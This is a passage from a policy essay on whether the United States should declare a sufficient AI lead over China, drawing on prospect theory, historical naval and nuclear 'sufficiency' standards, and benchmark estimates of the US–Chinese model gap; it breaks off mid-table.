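This leader refuses. The lead, the gamble and the odds are identical, and only the reference point has changed.

The benefit disappears if the lead falls below the floor. Suppose the lead has dropped to four months and a different gamble offers even odds of a six-month or a two-month lead.

| Lead and gamble | Judged against | Doing nothing | Gamble | Choice |
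|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months; gamble gives 12 or 2 | 12 months | −9.3 | −8.5 | Gamble |
| 7 months; gamble gives 12 or 2 | Floor of 6 | +1 | −1.4 | Do nothing |
| 4 months; gamble gives 6 or 2 | 12 months | −14.02 | −13.98 | Gamble, barely |
| 4 months; gamble gives 6 or 2 | Floor of 6 | −4.1 | −3.8 | Gamble |

A leader whose lead has shrunk to four months is more tempted to gamble when it compares that lead with the floor than when it compares it with its old 12-month lead. Having lost eight months of the old lead, it hardly notices losing two more, but it is only two months below the floor and can get all the way back to it by winning. A floor therefore makes leaders more careful while they are above it and somewhat less careful once they have fallen just below it.

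The odds each leader would accept show the size of the effect. With a lead of seven months, the leader who judges by the old lead of 12 months takes the gamble if it has at least a 46 per cent chance of success, while the one who judges by the floor requires at least 69 per cent.

These sums ignore another part of the theory, that people don't treat probabilities evenly. Tversky and Kahneman found that a certain loss of $100 was about as unpleasant as a 64 per cent chance of losing $200. A leader with that attitude would take the gamble with only a 36 per cent chance of success if they judged by the old 12 months, but would want about 80 per cent if they judged by the floor. So the simpler calculation probably understates how much the reference point matters.

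Later research mostly finds weaker loss aversion than the original figure of 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial gambles, and one of up to 1.73 from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. A large 2024 review by Brown and colleagues gives a figure between these and 2.25. A lower figure makes no difference to the leader who judges by 12 months, because both of that leader's options are losses and the same figure multiplies both. It does weaken the caution above the floor. At 1.31, and again treating probabilities evenly, the leader who judges by the floor would need a 59 per cent chance of success instead of 69.

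### Do goals act as reference points?

This assumes that leaders would adopt the official goal as their reference point. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, lists four possible reference points: the present situation, what a person had in the recent past, their goals, and their expectations. For a country whose lead has shrunk, these may all differ.

The best-known evidence that goals affect the sense of loss comes from *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999). In one problem, Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets herself a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, exhausted, after 35. People expect Sally to be pleased and Trish to be disappointed. Heath and his colleagues argued that goals produce loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, so that falling just short of a goal feels worse than narrowly beating it feels good. However, the sit-up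 problem asks people to imagine someone else's feelings, so it shows only how they think a goal affects a person.

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined 9,789,093 marathon finishing times and found that they bunched at round numbers such as four hours. Runners plan for the round number and adjust their effort near the finish to beat it, even though a time of 3:59 is hardly better than one of 4:01.

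Professional golfers are a harder test, because they are experts competing for a great deal of money. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. Par doesn't affect who wins a normal tournament, because the winner is whoever takes the fewest strokes in total. In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer compared more than 2.5 million putts. Golfers made putts for one stroke under par about two percentage points less often than comparable putts for par. They seem to have tried harder when a miss would put them over par, although a stroke counts the same either way.

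So a number with no practical importance can influence professionals even when they would do better to ignore it. But golfers learn about par as beginners and see it on every scorecard. If the White House announced a target this year, people would already have older ideas of what the American lead ought to be, and might judge the lead by those instead. The golfers and runners also changed how hard they tried, which is different from choosing a dangerous gamble.

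Richard Larrick, one of Heath's co-authors, later studied whether specific, challenging goals make people take more risks. In three experiments from a 2009 paper, listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, people with such a goal took more risks than people told to do their best. This is a problem for supporters of a sufficient lead, because a sufficient lead is a specific goal, while "get as far ahead as you can" resembles "do your best". The objection is weaker if the required lead is smaller than the present one, because a goal the country has already met isn't challenging.

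Another of Larrick's papers, from 2010, concerns a "cushion effect", in which people who have already reached a goal have room to take risks. A government 14 months ahead with a floor of six might then accept a gamble that could shorten its lead by five months, because it would still be above the floor. That would often be sensible, but it means a comfortable lead won't necessarily make a government cautious about everything.

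*How goal specificity shapes motivation*, by Wallace and Etkin (2018), helps explain what a maximal goal might do. They studied people with goals such as losing as much weight or paying off as much debt as possible. Without an end point, people tended to compare themselves with where they had started. People with a specific goal focused more on the end point.

For a country that wants the largest possible lead, the sense of loss therefore depends on the lead's history. Measured from its starting point, a seven-month lead is a loss if it has shrunk from 12 months and a gain of four months if it has grown from three. In the second case, a leader offered the earlier gamble of 12 months or two would refuse it, because keeping seven months has a value of +3.4 and the gamble has a value of +2.3. If the government then declared that the country needed a 12-month lead, seven months would become a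 shortfall of five, and the leader would take the gamble.

Anthropic's goal of 12 to 24 months is specific, but using it as a reference point would make the present American lead of about seven months feel like a loss. The psychological argument for naming a figure therefore applies only to figures that the country already meets. A government that needs a larger lead for safety work may still be right to aim for one, but it shouldn't expect announcing that goal to reassure people.

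No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on AI policy by giving people different statements of the American goal and comparing the risks they took. RAND's exercises on how to respond to AGI come closer to the subject, but they didn't vary the goal. A useful experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell some current and former officials that the lead had risen to seven months and others that it had fallen to seven months, assign each a goal of "as large as possible", "at least six months" or "12 months", and then offer them all the same gamble.

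### From golfers to governments

Jack Levy, a political scientist who wrote several of the main reviews of prospect theory in international relations in the 1990s, thought the theory was useful for studying states but warned against applying it casually. The theory describes individuals, while governments usually make decisions in groups. Laboratory experimenters also state the odds and can tell people what counts as a loss, whereas leaders in a crisis have to guess the odds and may each have a different idea of what they are losing.

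He was also concerned that a historian could pick the reference point after seeing what a leader did. The historian could say that a president who gambled must have been judging by the old 12 months, and that one who refused must have been judging by the floor. Because the theory would then fit any decision, it could not explain why the leader made that one. Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that no formal theory of framing existed, which leaves the problem unsolved. To test the idea on a government, researchers would need evidence of its reference point from before the decision, such as private memos or minutes.

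The group problem is particularly serious for AI because several departments and Congress all influence the result, and they may judge it by different standards. The president might think in terms of dominance, the Commerce Department in generations of chips, and the Pentagon in what the armed forces could do last year. Declaring a minimum lead could give them a common standard. But each might keep using its old one, so that a seven-month lead looked like success to one department and failure to another.

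Levy also argued that people get used to gains faster than to losses. A country soon treats a new lead as normal, but after losing a lead it keeps comparing itself with what it used to have. Many officials remember a better position because estimates of the American lead in models used to be much higher. If Levy is right, they may keep comparing the current lead with it for years after the government has announced a lower floor.

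The floor might still discourage gambling even if it doesn't completely replace 12 months as the leader's reference point. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that people may use more than one reference point at once. Suppose a leader with a seven-month lead judges the first gamble against both 12 months and the floor, then takes a weighted average of the two results. The leader would refuse the gamble even if 12 months had three times as much weight as the floor. With Tversky and Kahneman's treatment of probability included, the leader would refuse only if 12 months had no more than about 1.6 times the floor's weight.

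People may not average this way, however. In four studies, *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* examined how people felt about reaching one goal and missing another in academic work and fitness. A success combined with a failure felt worse than the two feelings added together. A government that set separate floors for models, chips, robots and military use might therefore feel worse about missing one than its success in the other three would suggest.

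Some risk-taking may have little to do with where the reference point is. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) used National Football League records and a laboratory experiment to compare how people act against a rival and against an ordinary opponent. Rivalry increased risk-taking and physical arousal, and it made people more eager to win rather than more careful not to lose. If American leaders take risks because the opponent is China, setting a different target for the lead would not remove that reason.

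How leaders feel about the new figure would matter too. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) found that people were often loss averse when they felt good about their reference point, but often cared more about gains when they felt bad about it. An official who regards a six-month floor as an admission of decline might therefore care more about gains. If such an official weighed gains about 20 per cent more heavily than losses, the gamble the floor was meant to discourage would become attractive again.

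### Who benefits from calling it a loss

Some of the people who tell the government it is losing the AI race have something to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used competition with China since 2017. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Scale AI and Palantir warned of Chinese progress while seeking and winning Pentagon contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

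Transformer accepts that many people who make this argument believe it. The magazine isn't neutral either, since its main funder has supported think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's export controls, as the article discloses. China's models are close behind, even if some people profit from warning about it.

These warnings are easy to use when the goal is the largest possible lead, because any narrowing of the gap counts as a failure. A company can point to one impressive Chinese model and ask for money or lighter regulation without showing that the United States is in danger. If the government had declared a minimum lead of six months, the company would have to argue that the lead was close to the minimum or that the minimum was too low. Others could check the first claim and dispute the second.

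But if falling below six months triggered emergency spending, companies and officials who wanted it would have a strong reason to produce an estimate of five and a half. Estimates of the lead vary by several months, so they could easily find one. The floor would then become a trigger for alarm, as happened in Britain after it declared how large a navy was enough. In the worked example, the risk of a gamble is also greatest at the floor, because a leader who believes the country has just dropped below it will take more chances than one who is still thinking about a distant 12 months.

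A government could reduce this danger by setting the floor well below the present lead, or by deciding beforehand what to do if the lead falls below it. If the plan for a lead of five months is to repair computer networks faster and review chip smuggling, a frightened leader at least has a safer option than a gamble. But a very low floor may not be safe, and a leader in a crisis can ignore a plan.

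### What leaders say and what they believe

What a president regards as a loss may take much longer to change than the official goal, which he can change with one signature. If Trump believes in the ten-year lead he has claimed, an estimate of seven months will shock him whatever the official goal is. If he was exaggerating, his actual reference point could be almost anything.

A goal might influence people by changing what they expect. Young (2024), in *Expectations or rational expectations*, models a planner who sets goals for a worker because the two disagree about how hard the worker should work. In the model, the goal sets the worker's expectations, and the worker dislikes falling short of them. A White House that declares a six-month lead to be enough is in a similar position to the planner. But if officials expect Congress to punish them for any narrowing of the lead, they will probably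 still treat narrowing as a loss.

Official wording can matter even if nobody's beliefs change. A written floor can determine which licences an agency approves or when a department must report to the president, and civil servants can follow the rule without sharing the feeling behind it. Official wording can also affect people abroad. Transformer reports that when the American plan for AI dominance came out in July 2025, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its first line made life harder for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but the effect it describes would not depend on what Trump privately believes.

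A supporter of the largest possible lead might want to preserve the sense of loss because it keeps a government alert. According to the 1992 formula, a leader who judges by 12 months feels a slip from 12 months to 11 about three times as strongly as one who judges by a floor of six. The first leader may respond by improving security at the laboratories or recruiting researchers, which would be far better than gambling. The second may do nothing until the lead is nearly gone. This is a serious drawback when a lead can shrink by several months in a year and new policies take time to work. Regular reports on the lead would reduce this problem, because officials could respond to the trend before they felt a loss.

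Leaders' beliefs about the danger probably matter more than which goal they choose. A president who thinks a six-month lead leaves the power grid open to attack has good reason to worry about a seven-month lead too, and calling it sufficient would be false reassurance. If tests showed that power companies could repair newly discovered flaws in three months, the same president would have reason to be comfortable with seven, at least for the grid. Announcing a floor would then reflect a change in the country's security, and leaders would be more likely to believe it.

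## What happened when states declared a level to be enough

No government has yet declared a sufficient lead in AI and kept to it, so the closest evidence comes from warships and nuclear weapons. Several states have declared a certain quantity of these to be enough. They usually kept to the limit, but this rarely ended the alarm, which tended to shift to something the limit didn't cover.

### Britain and the next two navies

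In 1889 the British government adopted the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy had to be at least as strong as any two other navies combined. Britain's most likely enemies were France and Russia, which might fight together. Britain planned to go from 50 battleships to 65 and from 40 of the larger cruisers to 100 between 1889 and 1894, according to *Naval Defence Bill* in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament. The spending resolution, also in Hansard, allowed £21.5 million for this.

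By one measure, Britain didn't need the new ships. A critic quoted in Hansard used figures that the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, had given a year earlier. They put Britain's armoured ships at 311,000 tons by April 1890, France's at 184,000 and Italy's at 100,000, so Britain would already exceed the next two fleets combined. Another critic in Hansard asked whether France would build more ships in reply and where the policy would end. Haas and Witkoski (2023) write that France and Russia did increase their naval spending.

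The minister who presented the plan in 1889 called equality with two navies an "ideal state". In December 1893, with the target date approaching, a speaker in Parliament called it the "minimum standard of security" and compared the fleet with those of France and Russia to see if Britain still met it. A few months later the cabinet agreed to another large building programme. William Gladstone, the prime minister, opposed it and resigned.

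Politicians also kept changing the definition. In November 1908 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted that the standard meant having 10 per cent more capital ships (the largest warships) than the next two navies combined, according to Hansard (1908). By then one of those navies was American, and hardly anyone in Britain expected a war with the United States. Asquith gave a new definition in May 1909. Hansard's *Two Power Navy Standard* records an MP asking whether he should withdraw the standard altogether.

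### The scare of 1909

The two-power standard was still official policy when Britain had its worst naval scare. In *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, Sondhaus traces the scare to HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906 that made all earlier designs obsolete. Britain had a huge surplus of older battleships, but it was only about a year ahead of Germany in the new type.

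The previous government had recommended starting four capital ships a year. The Liberals, who wanted money for social programmes, started three, three and two over three years, four fewer in total than recommended. Germany increased its own rate to four a year. In January 1909 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany would have at least 13 of the new ships by 1912 and might have 17 or even 21. The higher figures were based on intelligence that German shipyards were starting work early. The shipyards had actually started only one dreadnought a month early and collected materials early for two ships.

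The Spectator (1909), a British weekly, noted that the talk was all about dreadnoughts, although the First Lord mentioned the "mighty fleet" of older ships in passing. The government had budgeted for four new ships, with four more if needed, and in July it decided to build all eight (The Spectator, 1909). Winston Churchill, who had argued in cabinet for no more than four, later joked that they had compromised on eight after the Admiralty demanded six and the economists offered four.

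A supporter of the largest possible lead could fairly say that Britain caused the panic by cutting its programme. The four extra ships exactly made up the shortfall from the earlier recommendation, and steady building might have avoided the panic. But Sondhaus shows that the Conservative opposition was using the navy to attack spending on old-age pensions, and it might have found another figure to complain about.

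### A 60 per cent margin

In March 1912 Churchill, who had become First Lord the year before, told Parliament that the two-power standard had lost "much of its good sense", since the danger now came from a single navy close to Britain. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912), he said people had started counting the United States among the two powers to justify ships that Britain needed for other reasons. People had therefore fitted the standard to the building programme, at least in part.

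His replacement was a 60 per cent superiority over Germany in dreadnoughts. He also announced how Britain would respond to any change in Germany's plans. It would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme, and would cut its own programme if Germany cut. His figures for the next six years were as follows:

| German plan | German ships | British ships | British ships per German ship |
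|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Two ships added | 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| Three ships added | 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

Each extra ship Germany built would leave it further behind. Churchill also proposed a "holiday" for 1913, in which Germany would skip its three ships and Britain its five. They would not need a treaty, since each could see whether the other had started building.

He made a strong argument for a limited target. A battleship started to become obsolete on the day its design was fixed, and nearly three years of its short life passed before it was finished, so building one earlier than necessary meant having a worse ship. He rejected the idea of "the more the merrier" and wanted the minimum that would keep the country fully secure.

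The choice of 60 per cent also made sense given German thinking. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, held the common belief that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. With 16 British ships to every 10 German ones, Germany would have 62.5 per cent of Britain's strength, just under two-thirds. But Churchill warned that 60 per cent was enough only while Britain's older battleships were still useful, and that the margin would have to grow as they aged.

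Germany turned down the holiday and expanded its programme. In June an MP asked whether Britain was keeping to the 60 per cent standard. Churchill said the planned ships would meet it (Hansard, 1912) and gave a similar assurance the following February (Hansard, 1913). The opposition could still attack the government, but it now had to show that Britain was below a particular figure.

The 60 per cent margin covered the number of dreadnoughts but not how many were ready to fight, and the alarm shifted to readiness. Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys* records that later in 1912 Churchill told Parliament that the main feature of the new German law was a third squadron of eight battleships, which Germany would keep manned and ready all year, rather than the extra ships.

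By March 1913, according to The Spectator, Churchill said that Britain and Germany practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next few years, though they had made no bargain. Germany was by then spending more on its army, which may have mattered more than Churchill's formula. Britain's naval costs kept rising anyway, and a year later Churchill presented the largest naval estimates ever, The Spectator (1914) reported.

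### The Washington ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed to scrap many ships and mostly stop building battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with less for France and Italy.

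Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and received 60. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's, the same proportion as Tirpitz's two-thirds. By that standard, the American fleet could count on winning a battle near Japan if Japan had 60 per cent of its tonnage (a ratio of 1.67 to 1), but not if Japan had 70 per cent (1.43 to 1). A ratio that made Japan feel safe would therefore leave American admirals doubtful of victory. Japan accepted 60 per cent partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which made an attack harder at any ratio.

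In the United States and Britain, alarm about battleships fell for about a decade, and both countries saved a lot of money. The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in building cruisers of the largest permitted size. The London treaty of 1930 limited the number of these cruisers too. It allowed Japan about 70 per cent of American tonnage in some classes and equality in submarines, but many Japanese officers still considered the ratios humiliating. Japan demanded full equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936.

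The Soviet Union reacted similarly to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Such an agreement is possible, since Japan signed one in 1922, but the inferior ratio itself became a grievance and helped the officers who wanted to leave.

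### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to define enough by what American weapons could do instead of by the number of Soviet weapons. By his standard, the United States had enough if it could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian defines this as destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry.

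McNamara's analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 per cent of its industry, while 200 would kill 21 per cent and destroy 72 per cent. The second hundred would therefore kill less than half as many people as the first and add only 13 points of industrial damage. Further warheads would add even less for their cost. This gave him a reason to stop adding warheads regardless of the size of the Soviet force, as long as enough American weapons survived to reach their targets.

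McNamara still kept a large surplus of weapons. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he said that more than 2,200 weapons were on alert and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population. He justified the surplus by the need to plan for the worst plausible attack.

McNamara did limit the number of missiles. In a 1966 *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, he recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, but putting multiple warheads, each with its own target, on 400 of them and on new submarine missiles. He had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing such warheads, but he wanted a hedge in case it both developed them and built strong missile defences. According to a document in the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, the United States planned to keep its missile launchers at about 1,700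 from 1968 to 1972, while its missile warheads would rise from 1,400 in 1966 to more than 4,000 in 1972.

In 1967 McNamara, who had done more than any other official to define what was enough, told Americans that they had "no reason for alarm" about Soviet missile defences. He warned that if the United States built a heavy defence of its own, the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overcome it. But he did not rely on a sufficient level alone, and he then announced a lighter American system aimed at China, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records.

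Some of his colleagues never accepted the idea. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter about the official Paul Nitze, describes how he and McNamara drew opposite lessons from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. McNamara thought both sides had seen how dangerous it was and had no reason to repeat it. Nitze thought the Soviet Union had backed down because the United States was stronger, so losing that superiority would be dangerous even if the United States could still retaliate.

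### Nixon's sufficiency

When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in missiles, and he wanted to negotiate limits. Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, explains that the Soviet Union would never sign an agreement that accepted American "superiority", while conservatives in Washington would object if Nixon gave it up. He used the word "sufficiency" to try to satisfy both.

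The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) gives Nixon's definition. The United States had to:

1. be highly confident that it could retaliate well enough to deter a surprise attack on its nuclear forces
2. give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis
3. be able to prevent the Soviet Union from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage in a nuclear war than it suffered itself
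4. have defences that kept the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

None of these criteria contains a number. The third also brings back the comparison with the Soviet Union that McNamara's standard had largely avoided, because the United States would need to do more whenever the Soviet Union could cause more damage or protect itself better. Officials could use the criteria to defend almost any programme. Krepon says they were no barrier to new weapons, and he quotes David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, describing sufficiency as "a good word to use in a speech" and otherwise meaningless.

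Nixon approved the criteria after a meeting on 18 June 1969. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* shows that the criteria did little to restrain him or his advisers. He asked why multiple warheads mattered, since "enough is enough". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that they allowed the United States to hit more targets, and he opposed even a one-year halt to testing. Packard opposed a ban for the same reason. Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, warned that both countries might be worse off in ten years if both had multiple warheads, because Soviet missiles could carry more weight.

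The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054. In response, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. By McNamara's standard the difference in launchers hardly mattered, but the Jackson amendment made equality part of what counted as enough.

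The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own large missiles in the mid-1970s. Nitze and others then warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in one strike and still have many warheads left. Ronald Reagan used the warning in his 1980 campaign and greatly increased military spending as president. In 1983 a commission he had appointed, led by Brent Scowcroft, pointed out that the land-based missiles shouldn't be judged apart from the submarines and bombers, because all three would be very hard to destroy at the same time.

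McNamara had considered nearly the same danger in 1966. He concluded in his memorandum that American missiles could still retaliate adequately if the Soviet Union had accurate multiple warheads but no extensive missile defence. The 1972 treaty on missile defences kept the Soviet Union from having one, so the United States could probably still have met McNamara's standard throughout the alarm. People were alarmed because they were judging by whether the two sides were equal, or by whether one type of missile would survive.

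### Reasonable sufficiency

In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, adopted the principle of "reasonable sufficiency", meaning forces strong enough to repel an attack but not to launch one. Like Nixon's criteria, it included no number at first, and Western governments had reason to wonder whether it was only a slogan.

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years without asking for anything in return. It would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its European territory and that of its allies. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. NATO had feared a sudden attack by Soviet tanks for decades, so these cuts reduced the forces that worried it most.

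Western alarm declined a long way over the next two years, but Western governments would probably have relaxed after 1989 even without the 1988 announcement. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and the country had already agreed in 1987 to destroy its intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Communist governments in eastern Europe fell in 1989, and in 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty setting equal limits on tanks and other weapons. A supporter of the largest possible lead might add that the Soviet Union was giving up a contest it couldn't afford, and that it collapsed three years after the announcement. Economic failure and the independence movements in its republics explain that collapse much better than the loss of 10,000 tanks does. But Gorbachev's decision is still better evidence about a country accepting less than about a leading country choosing not to extend its lead.

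### How much the declared levels did

| Declared level | What grew outside it | Alarm afterwards | Other causes at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1889: equal to any two navies | Rivals' fleets, then a new type of battleship | Returned in 1893 and 1909 | Party politics, rivals' building |
| Britain, 1912: 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany | Number of ships kept ready | Eased on dreadnoughts, moved to readiness | German spending on its army |
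| Washington, 1922: ratio of 5:5:3 | Cruisers | Fell for a decade, but Japan's resentment grew | Debt after the war, a binding treaty |
| United States, 1960s: assured destruction, then sufficiency | Warheads per missile | Moved to equality and vulnerable missiles | Soviet build-up, arms talks |
| Soviet Union, 1986–88: reasonable sufficiency | Little | Fell sharply | Economic crisis, new leadership, treaties, revolutions of 1989 |

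Alarm fell furthest after 1922 and 1988, when governments destroyed or withdrew weapons that others could see. Treaties and a shortage of money accompanied both changes, so the new goal can't fully explain the drop in alarm. British governments kept the two-power standard, at least in name, through calm years and scares, which suggests that the standard affected the public mood less than what rivals were building.

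The limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles is the clearest sign that a declared level can have an effect of its own. Nixon kept the limit even as the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based missiles. A government seeking the largest possible lead in missiles would have dug more silos. But multiple warheads made the limit easy to keep, because the United States could hit many more targets without more silos.

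The goals may also have slowed building, but this is hard to judge because nobody knows what Britain or the United States would have built without them. Governments tend to name a level when they are already worried about money or a rival, so the years that follow are likely to be tense whatever the level is.

### From warships and warheads to AI

Some of these lessons apply fairly directly to AI. A breakthrough could make an existing lead irrelevant, as the dreadnought made Britain's lead in older battleships irrelevant. A limit on one quantity would encourage growth in another. The United States could hold its lead in chips at two generations while China made up for the gap by using more chips, just as the United States put more warheads on each missile when the number of missiles was limited.

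Two countries could also have incompatible goals. If the United States wanted to be 12 months ahead and China felt unsafe being more than six months behind, they could not both reach their goals. The Washington treaty avoided this problem for a while by limiting bases as well as ships. An AI agreement might similarly limit what a country does with its lead, such as how it uses AI in weapons, instead of reducing the lead.

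Other features of the old cases have no good equivalent in AI. Ships and missile silos were large and took years to build, so rivals could count them, although Britain's highest forecast in 1909 was still far too high. Hatz finds that researchers repeatedly say nuclear methods may not work for AI because models are software, progress is fast and agreements are hard to check. Several of the works she reviewed propose limiting advanced chips instead, since these are physical and come from few suppliers. Counting chips would still miss improvements in algorithms.

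A level of AI also goes out of date much faster than a stock of warheads. McNamara's 400 warheads would have done roughly the same damage ten years later, provided they survived an attack and the Soviet Union hadn't built good defences. A lead in AI is more like Churchill's lead in battleships, because it shrinks whenever the leader moves more slowly than its rival. A country therefore has to keep working to maintain a sufficient lead, and the cost may rise even if the target doesn't.

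But a battleship didn't help to design the next one, so Churchill lost little by waiting. A developer that delays building an advanced model also loses that model's help with research, which is a good reason to be wary of copying his rule that nobody should build anything before it is needed.

Ownership also matters. Churchill and McNamara could keep to a number because their governments ordered the ships and missiles, and production stopped when the orders did. Private companies build American frontier models for their own customers and investors. If the White House announced that a seven-month lead was enough, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not have to stop there. The government could loosen its export controls or spend less on widening the lead, but to hold the lead at a chosen size it would need legal power over the companies' training runs, which it doesn't have.

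## Measuring the lead

A lead in AI has no unit of measurement like the dreadnoughts Churchill could count to compare two navies. Serious estimates of the American lead in models range from Graylin's two or three months to about eight. If the minimum sufficient lead were set at six months, one official could cite a respectable source to call the country safe while another cited a different one to call for emergency spending.

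The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some give the lead in months, some are based on test scores, and others are based on computing power, chip production or how widely people use each country's AI.

### Months behind

Researchers estimate the lead in months using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that they give to many models. They find when American models were last at the level of the best Chinese model and count the months since then.

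Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch calculated how far behind Chinese models were on each day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

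Epoch AI puts the average gap for January to May 2026 at only four months, but this figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The comparison is a reasonable proxy for China and the United States as long as nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Epoch also used a more generous definition of catching up. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. Much of the difference between "seven months" in one chart and "four months" in the next therefore comes from the definition, so the two charts don't show that China nearly halved the gap.

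The choice of tests matters even more. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model only on hacking, using 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

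| Tests | How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |

CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of them were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. On one of these two, a programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which suggests that estimates from public benchmarks understate the lead.

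CAISI may have reason to favour American models, since part of its job is to help "advance American leadership in AI". It also placed Kimi K2 Thinking behind the leading American models in November 2025, and GLM-5.2 behind them in July 2026 (CAISI 2026). But the British results also put V4 Pro well behind where DeepSeek's own figures put it, and Britain has less reason to favour American companies.

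UK AISI's overall estimate is that recent Chinese open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It measures the time between release dates, which gives a shorter gap than Epoch's daily average. If China released a new best model every four months, and each was five months behind at release, the gap would grow from five months to nine before the next release and average seven. UK AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also cautions that its results apply only to hacking.

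### How a large gap can look like three points

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models in points or per cent. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 points. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

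CAISI's method helps to explain how this can be true of a model that is many months behind. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of success on any given task. How large that looks depends on how hard the tasks are:

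| Chinese model solves | American model solves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
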